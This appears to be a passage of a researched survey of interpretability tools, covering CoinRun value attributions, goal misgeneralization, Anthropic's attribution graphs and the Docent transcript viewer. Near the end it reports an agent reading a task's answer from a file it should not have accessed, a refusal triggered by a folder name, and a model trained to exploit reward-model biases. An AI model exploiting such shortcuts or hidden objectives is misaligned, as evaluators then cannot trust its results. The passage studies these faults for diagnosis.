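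| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 × first group |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 × first group |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 × second group |

The first group is (2, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). The method does not allow negative numbers, so groups cannot cancel each other out. Real attributions can be negative, so the program first separates the positive and negative parts and stacks them in one table. In the CoinRun network, each group came out close to a single channel, so the method mostly selected the channels that mattered most to the value.

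The team labelled each group by hand after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly, using names such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left". The more common technique of generating an image from scratch to maximise a unit's activation produced only clouds of colour. Some labels stayed ambiguous, including "agent or enemy moving right". The group labelled as a coin detector also responded to one of the speed squares when the character was running right at full speed. The team found this only by repeating the search separately for each screen position.

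The finished viewer plays back a level with one colour per group. One panel shows the objects that raise the value estimate and another shows those that lower it, next to a timeline and the action probabilities. The attribution is very concentrated. On one screen, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total. The program therefore spreads the colour over neighbouring positions, which makes it visible but somewhat less precise.

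### Missed jumps and false coins

The team reported that the agent failed about 1 level in 200, but its failures in a test of 10,000 levels add up to 0.73 per cent, or about 1 in 140. The team stepped through several failures in the viewer. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The character drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform the character was about to land on moved below the edge of the screen.

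The team attributed many failures to the agent's lack of memory, often combined with an unlucky random choice of action. This is plausible, but the article does not report training an agent with memory to see whether these deaths stop. Replaying the video alone might have been enough to notice the hidden buzzsaw.

The viewer was more clearly necessary for a second kind of error, in which the value estimate jumped as if an object had appeared that was not there. The team called these jumps hallucinations. To find them, it searched for steps with an unusually high or low advantage, a measure of how much better or worse things turned out than the critic had estimated. The one-step version is

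surprise = reward + γ × next value − present value

and the version the team used adds the surprises of later steps with shrinking weights. In one case the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. If it then returned to 95, the surprise at that step was 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.03. The attribution display traced the rise to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which had activated the coin group. The shape was next to a wall, as real coins always were.

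In the other case, the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the crouching character, in grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw group. This explanation is less secure because most groups had large positive and negative attributions on that screen, and a good part of the total fell outside the groups. The team could not explain this well. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did, so the team found faults in the critic but did not find a cause of failure.

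### Editing the weights to test a label

If a group really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills intact. The team removed a group by changing the weights of the next layer. If v is the group's direction among the channels, each list of channel activations x is in effect replaced by

x − (v · x / ‖v‖²) × v

which takes out the part of x that lies along v. Because each group was close to a single channel, this nearly amounts to disconnecting that channel. The team then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by cause.

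| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw group | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy group | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 37 to 1,276, while the other kinds stayed level or fell slightly. Removing the enemy group did not affect deaths by buzzsaw, so the two edits serve as controls for each other. The enemy edit had a less specific effect. Deaths from right-moving enemies rose eightfold, perhaps because enemies can change direction after the agent sees them and before it hits them.

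In the last row of the table, an agent that cannot see buzzsaws dies from them in 32.20 per cent of levels, 31.83 points more than the original agent. The edit added 12.39 points, so by this measure it removed about two fifths (12.39 / 31.83) of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. The network must also detect buzzsaws in ways the label does not cover. When the team repeated the editing procedure, it could not remove more than about 50 per cent of the ability to avoid buzzsaws without damaging other skills.

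This is much stronger evidence than a convincing set of image patches, but it also shows the label's limits. "Buzzsaw" correctly names something the group does, but a developer relying on that label would have missed more than half of what makes the agent jump over a buzzsaw. The edits only made the agent worse, and the team left open whether the same technique could repair a fault.

### More levels, clearer features

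The team found meaningful groups only in agents trained on many levels. With 100 levels, the value estimate climbed smoothly to the end, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the groups picked out background objects that have no effect on play. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network needs varied training data to form features people can understand, and usually will form them if the data is varied enough. The kind of variety has to match the kind of feature, so clear features for objects require varied objects or layouts. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has simple rules and few visual patterns, and the team found clear features for objects but not for anything simpler or more abstract.

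To test the idea, the team chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, then judged what share of eight groups per agent was interpretable.

| Training levels | New levels completed, average | Agent 1, rater 1 | Agent 1, rater 2 | Agent 2, rater 1 | Agent 2, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
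| 100 | 63.0% | 52.5% | 8.75% | 15% | 3.75% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 22.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 11.25% | 10% | 15% | 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 45% | 26.25% | 23.75% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90% | 56.25% | 53.75% | 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 83.75% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91.25% | 70% | 96.25% | 77.5% |

The trend is clear from 1,000 levels up, but the raters often disagreed. For the first agent trained on 100 levels, one rater found 52.5 per cent of the groups interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. One rater being more generous doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because at 10,000 levels the first rater gave the higher score to one agent and the second rater gave the higher score to the other. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the agents got better at new levels, but the average rating fell from 20 to 14 per cent.

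Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis highly unproven. The raters could guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value curve, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Some of the link between good ratings and good play on new levels may also come from the definition of "interpretable". A group lost marks if the value attribution did not make sense, for instance if it concerned background objects. But an agent that has memorised 100 levels may really use the background to tell where it is, so a display that shows this would be accurate.

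### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels that had the coin in its usual place, against the wall at the right-hand end, but varied the position of nearly everything else. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin moved. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

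Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. An agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. This differs from reward hacking because the reward function has no flaw, and from ordinary failure because the agent still acts competently. An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), explains that "goal" here means only a description that helps predict what the agent does. It need not correspond to anything stored in the network, so a developer can't count on finding it by inspecting the network.

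An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, because the coin may be on its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. They attributed the difference to the agent being better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin, because it holds skill constant. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some small effect.

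Varying the coin's position in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle it anywhere. This fix takes little effort, but the developer first has to suspect that the coin's position matters.

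### How a coin feature fits with an agent that ignores coins

In the viewer, the coin had its own colour and usually raised the value estimate, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin. Hilton and colleagues had described the weakness in that inference when discussing why some attributions had an unexpected sign. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network can assign 1 point to each, 3 points to the coin and −1 to the wall, or both points to the wall.

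| Points for coin | Points for wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three networks give the same value on every training level, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. They differ only on screens outside the training levels.

Attribution should distinguish the three, but the labels it relies on have the same problem. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 2 for an end wall and by 1 for a coin. In training the two appear together and the activation is 3, so all the unit's strongest examples contain a coin, and a person may well label it "coin". If the coin is moved to the middle of a level, the activation there is only 1, while the bare wall still produces 2. Top examples exaggerate how closely a feature is tied to whatever appears in them, which also affects the labels in viewers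 for language models.

Even a perfect explanation of the value estimate would not explain the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through in all 114 trials. The policy had learned to move right, not to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value. Value attributions can't reveal this, because the agent does not use the value estimate to choose its actions. The CoinRun interface can also attribute the probability of an action, which is more closely related to what the agent will do.

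### The same interface after the test

The viewer and the behavioural result come from different agents. Hilton and colleagues trained a small network for 2 billion steps on the original CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained a larger kind of network for 200 million steps on the version in Procgen, a later collection of games. That version has no speed squares. The two findings might therefore disagree because the agents differed, and not because the viewer's display conflicts with how its own agent behaves.

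A forum post by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, partly closes this gap. They ran Hilton and colleagues' published agent on levels with a moved coin, and this agent too ignored the coin unless it bumped into it. In the interface, the coin generally no longer had any positive attribution on these levels. When they recomputed the groups from the new levels, coins appeared in several groups, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no group picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. They called these results inconclusive. A plot of the value estimate through one episode was clearer, showing a far larger rise near the right-hand wall than near the coin.

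Jacob Hilton, the lead contributor to the interface, wrote the most detailed reply to the post. He agreed that the agent "is best described as trying to get to the end of the level", but raised several doubts about the new displays. The published agent had learned with the speed squares, and the test levels lacked them, so its input had changed in more than the coin's position. jbkjr and Langosco had also formed new groups from the new levels, as well as computing the attributions on them, so the old coin direction might still have influenced the value, but too weakly to be selected as a group. Hilton suggested keeping the original groups and computing only the attributions on the new levels.

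He also pointed out that a drop in attribution can have two causes. Suppose the coin group originally has an activation of 4 and an average slope of 0.5, so its attribution is 2. If the attribution falls to 0.5, either the activation has dropped to 1 because the early layers no longer recognise the coin away from its wall, or the slope has dropped to 0.125 because the later layers no longer use it. Hilton expected a mixture of both. A developer could separate them by recording the activation and slope for the same coin in both positions. Hilton also gave an example of misleading top patches from his own article. All the top patches for one group showed buzzsaws, but in play the group often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

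In judging the tool, it matters that researchers discovered the fault by moving the coin, and that the interface helped explain it only afterward. Nothing in the original display had led anyone to doubt that the coin was the goal.

### Related faults in other networks

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes, where a simulated mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of these agents, trained with cheese in the top right five-by-five squares, and identified several channels that track the cheese's position. The network represents this position even on levels where the agent often heads for the corner, so an accurately labelled feature may not determine the agent's goal.

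In another maze, the agent had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A heat map from training could have correctly highlighted the yellow line without showing whether its colour or its shape mattered.

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward, with no policy involved. Their error on ordinary test data was low, but they badly misjudged the reward in unfamiliar situations. For example, an image optimised from scratch got a predicted reward of 724, while a coin in the Procgen game is worth 10. Filan's inspection tools showed that the networks did not properly represent the relevant features, but did not make clear what the networks computed instead.

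The split between value and action has also appeared in language models. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, fitted a simple formula that ranks an agent's possible actions from its hidden activations. In a navigation task, the formula picked the best action while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. Pushing the activations along the formula's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. A different direction, learned from how activations change when the value of an action changes, worked better and raised one model's average score in a simulated web shop from 0.358 to 0.452. The researchers built the formula, whereas the CoinRun critic is part of the agent's training, but in both cases the information a person can read from the network does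 not determine what the agent does.

Finding such faults still depends heavily on a person thinking of the right test. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a Minecraft agent by displaying its attention and placing it in staged situations. They knew that vision networks often rely on incidental cues, so they placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and kept it from walking away. In about 30 per cent of episodes, the agent killed the villager, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk.

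Developers can automate part of this search by having the training program select the levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that such methods can increase the share of rare mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner, and that this sometimes prevents the fault. This works only if someone has already built a generator that can move the cheese. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a program to derive two possible goals from unlabelled play on the new levels. A person saw one typical image for each goal and chose the one with the coin. After further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, up from 59.13.

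## Attribution graph viewers: tracing a language model's computation

The CoinRun interface divided one number, the value estimate, among the units of one layer. An attribution graph does something similar for a language model's next word, then repeats the division for each unit that contributed, so the user can follow a chain of steps from that word back to the prompt.

A transformer, the network behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately, with units like those in the fruit network. At the end, the transformer uses the last position's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and softmax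 turns the logits into probabilities.

### Attention viewers and the dispute over them

Early viewers for transformers drew the attention layers. Each one contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector q for the position that is reading and a key vector k for every position it can read from:

attention from i to j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over every position m that i can read

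Here d is the number of components in each vector. If the scaled products for three words are 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which draws these attention weights as lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. A second view shows the attention patterns from every head as a grid of thumbnails. The language model BERT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so each input produces 384 patterns. A third view multiplies the query and key vectors component by component, as LAMVI did with word vectors. The weakness of both is that the products depend on arbitrary axes.

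Vig's example closest to debugging concerns gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", GPT-2 continued as if "She" meant the nurse and "He" meant the doctor. BertViz showed an attention head that linked each pronoun to the same noun. Vig proposed that the tool could help locate the source of such bias, but did not test whether switching off the head would change the continuation.

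Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain an output at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. The weights agreed only weakly with how much the prediction depended on each word. For one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but when they moved the attention to "was", they got practically the same prediction.

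This can happen because a recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours. If two words' vectors would each contribute −3 to the score, any division of attention between them gives −3. Consistent with this explanation, the rank correlation between attention and a slope-based measure of importance on film reviews was about 0.37 for the recurrent network, but about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately.

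In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand for each text, whereas a real network has to compute its weights. They trained whole networks to produce different attention with similar predictions, and the attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's had. They also gave the original weights to a simple model that saw each word in isolation. When spotting diabetes in hospital records, this model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights held information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide one explanation, but not the only one.

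*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned networks with one attention layer, so neither side's results carry over directly to a transformer with hundreds of heads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the debate to earlier arguments about saliency maps. The basic difficulty for debugging is that an attention weight shows where a head read from, but not what information it took or what later layers did with it.

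### A substitute model built from sparse features

Single MLP units are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the MLP layers with a larger set of sparse features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

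The replacement is a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the vector at one layer, takes a weighted sum and outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature can contribute to the output of the MLP at its own layer and at every later one:

estimated output of MLP layer ℓ = sum of activation × output vector for layer ℓ, over all features in layers 1 to ℓ

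Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and true outputs, plus a penalty for activating many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5 per cent.

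Errors add up when the features replace all the MLP layers at once. The substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study one prompt, the program makes a corrected version of the substitute. It runs the original model, records its attention weights and the scaling factors that keep its vectors to a standard size, and holds them fixed. It also adds "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

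### Computing and pruning the graph

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest outputs. With attention fixed, each feature affects later ones in a straight line, so the program doesn't need the averaging of slopes used by integrated gradients in the CoinRun interface:

strength of a link = activation of the source × weight from source to target

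If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the link has a strength of 2. The strengths of the links into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program removes the less influential nodes. Suppose the output "Austin" receives 3 from a "say Austin" feature and 1 from "Texas". "Say Austin" in turn receives 2 from "Texas", 1 from "capital" and 1 from an error node. The program converts the links into each node to shares, ignoring their signs, then multiplies the shares along each path to the output and adds up the paths:

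"say Austin" = 0.75

"Texas" = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

"capital" = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

error = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

It ranks the nodes and keeps the top ones that together account for no more than 80 per cent of the total influence. In this invented case it would keep only "say Austin" and "Texas", which make up 79 per cent, and discard "capital", although the question cannot be answered without it. Ignoring signs can also give a high rank to a feature whose effects cancel because it raises the output by one path and lowers it equally by another.

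Ameisen and colleagues show how different thresholds change the graph for a made-up acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The team calls its thresholds arbitrary. It keeps links that carry about 98 per cent of the remaining influence, whereas *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 95 per cent. The number of links in a graph depends partly on this choice, so it is a poor measure of how complicated the model's computation was.

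### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the viewer to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The paper investigates whether the model worked out the state first or had simply memorised a link between the two cities.

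The user starts from the output node and follows its strongest links backwards. Clicking on a feature shows text that activates it and the tokens it makes more likely, which the user draws on to write a label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human ones more reliable. The user then groups features with similar roles into a "supernode". For instance, several Texas features respond to different contexts, such as the state's law and government, but all push towards "Austin" here. The team tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

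The finished diagram showed "Dallas" activating "Texas" and "capital" activating "say a capital", with both routes leading to "say Austin". "Dallas" also linked directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

To test the diagram, the team went back to the original model and suppressed one group at a time.

| Change to the original model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
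| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The answer "Sacramento" is the strongest evidence in the example that the model doesn't rely only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, because that link alone wouldn't lead it to California's capital.

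The effects on other features are weaker evidence. During these tests, the program holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer and keeps attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly guarantees the direct effects drawn in the graph, so only the indirect effects and the effect on the answer really test the graph. They also usually picked the layer that gave the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. The swap shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much they normally contribute to it compared with the shortcut.

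Lindsey and colleagues used the viewer to find evidence that the model plans rhymes in advance, though they had expected it to improvise each line and choose a rhyme at the end. The graph for a couplet about a carrot contained "rabbit" features at the line break, before the second line began. Replacing them with a feature for "green" affected the final word only when the team did it at that line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

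### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to determine precisely. All the examples they published are successes.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure the share of the influence on an answer that can be traced back through features to the prompt, rather than to an error node. In the small invented graph above, this score would be about 0.81 before pruning if "Texas" and "capital" traced fully back to the prompt, because the error node supplies the other 0.19. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61 and completeness was 0.80. Nearly two fifths of the influence therefore came from error nodes, which show the user only that something is missing. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, completeness was almost the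 same, at 0.78, but the score fell to 0.37.

The parts that remain are reasonably informative about the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. Some of that agreement may be built in, for the reason given above. When the team made the same changes to the corrected substitute and the original, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so a long chain of steps needs more testing than a short one.

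Three published failures show what a user can miss. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced "B" to the letter beside the right date, but didn't show how the model identified that date. The model made that choice through attention, which the graph treats as given. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the model's refusal to its source. The graph also omits inactive features. A model may invent an answer because something switched off its "can't answer" features, but the user won't see those features unless they think to add them.

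*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. This directly addresses the multiple-choice problem, but not errors or inactive features.

### When a label is wrong

Every path in the viewer also depends on labels that people infer from examples, and those labels can change with the text the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that most activated one unit in BERT's last layer in different collections of text. The sentences were questions about the meanings of songs in a collection from Quora, historical statements that began with a date in one from Wikipedia, and descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and bags in novels. Anyone who used only one collection would have labeled the unit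 confidently, without seeing that the label didn't fit the others.

The team then had pairs of people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how it had chosen the sentences. Both people found a pattern for 20 of 25 units and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. So a clear pattern was not evidence that the unit itself meant anything. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction tend to be alike. Each collection also occupies its own region, which explains why a unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

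Sparse features should be less prone to this, because training favours features that are rarely active. Anthropic's viewer also shows examples from several text collections, including weak and medium activations as well as the strongest. Features from larger transcoders scored better when language models assessed them.

Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled addition features from text examples. They found these mistakes by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and checking exactly when each feature was active. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had labelled it as representing any sum ending in 5. A developer relying on that label would expect the feature to be active for 12 + 13 too. The team expects labels to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list every case.

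In another test, the team wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so a label such as "say 'during'" was too broad for any single feature. Larger transcoders split concepts more finely, which reduces the error but leaves the user more features to group. Before relying on a feature's label, users can test it by writing new prompts that should and should not activate the feature.

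### Neuronpedia and the replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the attribution graph viewer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, hosts the viewer, and anyone can use it to enter a prompt, then label and share the resulting graph. The accompanying library, *circuit-tracer*, lets users set features to any value and rerun the model. It first supported two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

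Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, later reviewed the replications on the site. Independent groups had reproduced many of the original findings with their own programs. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs, which shows interest in the tool but not whether it helped anyone find a fault. The small models' behaviour was often less interesting than Haiku's, and there were often too many error nodes for users to trace the important paths.

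The review also points out that attribution graphs can split a single structure into many separate features, a problem that better reconstruction would not necessarily solve. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs instead show many features, each for a particular combination of digits. They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but they don't directly show how it adds numbers in general. A developer who finds the path behind one wrong sum would need graphs for many others to learn which of them the same fault affects.

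Training transcoders for larger models takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for training transcoders at scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the tracing method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images, though human experts still have to work out the final path.

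*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to image generators. It tested whether changing selected features could correct a model's bias towards certain colours. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the bias more often than changing features chosen because they were active together, and it destroyed the pictured object less often. In one of the generators, however, changing the features chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

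### Automating the reading

Labelling features by hand is slow, and *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes its author spending several days annotating printed activations. That work led to a program, presented in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), that runs prompts that share a concept but differ in context, and groups features by how they respond. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results show the need for a check much like this one, although the program can only reveal differences that its prompts test.

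*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) presents a method that groups nodes automatically. For the Dallas prompt, it produced supernodes similar to those people had made on Neuronpedia. This is a modest test, because it covers only one famous example and people's groups may be wrong. Using the automatic groups to correctly predict the results of interventions on prompts nobody had analysed would be more convincing. The Neuronpedia review lists as open questions how well language models can read these graphs and whether they can run the whole cycle of forming and testing hypotheses.

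### Looking for hidden faults

The best test of the viewer on a fault used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was to give recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases and were surprised that the features were active in every conversation with the model's assistant character, even when no bias was relevant.

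Suppressing these features changed the behaviour. After a list of law schools, the model had urged the user to call the emergency services in 42 per cent of 50 samples and to vote in 56 per cent. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6 and 0 per cent. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the graph showed that most of the support for this answer came from ordinary cooking features and bypassed the bias features. Removing only the bias features might therefore leave some of the behaviour in place, though here suppressing them strongly did change the answer to "vegetables".

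The viewer helped the team explain a fault, but they knew what kind to look for, so the case doesn't show that the viewer would expose an unknown one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with these methods would quite likely miss the important computation, and that finding nothing should only slightly reduce a developer's suspicion that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic has nonetheless begun to try the graphs on its large models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the graphs as one of several experimental tools used alongside behavioural tests in the alignment assessment. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still thought it was unclear whether current methods of this kind can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

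## Transcript viewers: examining the behaviour of language-model agents

An attribution graph explains one token of a model's output, but an agent built on a language model may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single task. The agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly and lets it use tools, for example to run commands, edit files or search the web. The program keeps a transcript of the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, and every tool call and its result.

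Unlike a log of paddle positions, a transcript is already in words, so a developer could read it directly, but the amount of text makes this difficult. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Introducing Docent* that running a suite of 100 tasks ten times each produces millions of tokens. Most published results report only the share of tasks solved, which, like a reward total, doesn't show why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent may fail because the test machine lacked a program it needed, or succeed because somebody left the answer in a file.

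### Docent

Meng and colleagues built Docent at the research lab Transluce so that language models could do most of the reading. The program summarises each transcript and links the summary's points to the passages that support them. The user searches by typing a question, such as whether the agent did anything irrelevant to its task. A model looks for matches in every transcript and writes a short description of each one. To cluster the matches, a large model proposes categories and a smaller one assigns each description to a category. The program then adjusts the categories to cover nearly all the matches with little overlap.

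Docent also saves the state of the agent's virtual machine during a run. The user can return to a saved point, change a message or a line of code, and let the agent continue from there.

The team's most thorough example uses InterCode, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o made five attempts at each of 79 tasks and succeeded in 68.6 per cent of them. The team clustered the reasons the agent got stuck, noticed that many involved missing tools, and clustered again by tool. It then installed the missing packages and connected the test machine to the internet, and the success rate rose to 78 per cent. Roughly three in ten of the original failures therefore came from the test machine's setup.

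This repair had a measured effect, but finding the missing packages may not have required a language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for evaluators, suggests searching transcripts for standard error messages such as "command not found". That search would probably have found many of them.

The agent never solved the remaining eleven tasks. The researchers examined these by hand and found that four were broken. Two had a wrong answer key, and two required the agent to look at an image that the program couldn't show it. For the other seven, the researchers gave hints or edited the agent's output and resumed the run, and the agent solved five. In one of those five, the agent had found a file named "hidden" but ignored it until the researchers pointed it out.

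These edits suggest where the agent went wrong, but a success after an edit may be luck, even if the agent had failed repeatedly before it. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Resuming several times from the same point without the edit would show how much of the success was due to the edit.

The team had better evidence on Cybench, a harder set of hacking contests. They searched for unintended shortcuts and found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the flag from a configuration file it should not have been able to access. When the team removed the flag from the tool's output, the agent failed in all ten new attempts.

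In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message displayed a file path containing "harmful_tools". Claude complied when this part of the path was changed to "tools". The refusal would have counted as good behaviour in a safety score, although the folder name had apparently prompted it.

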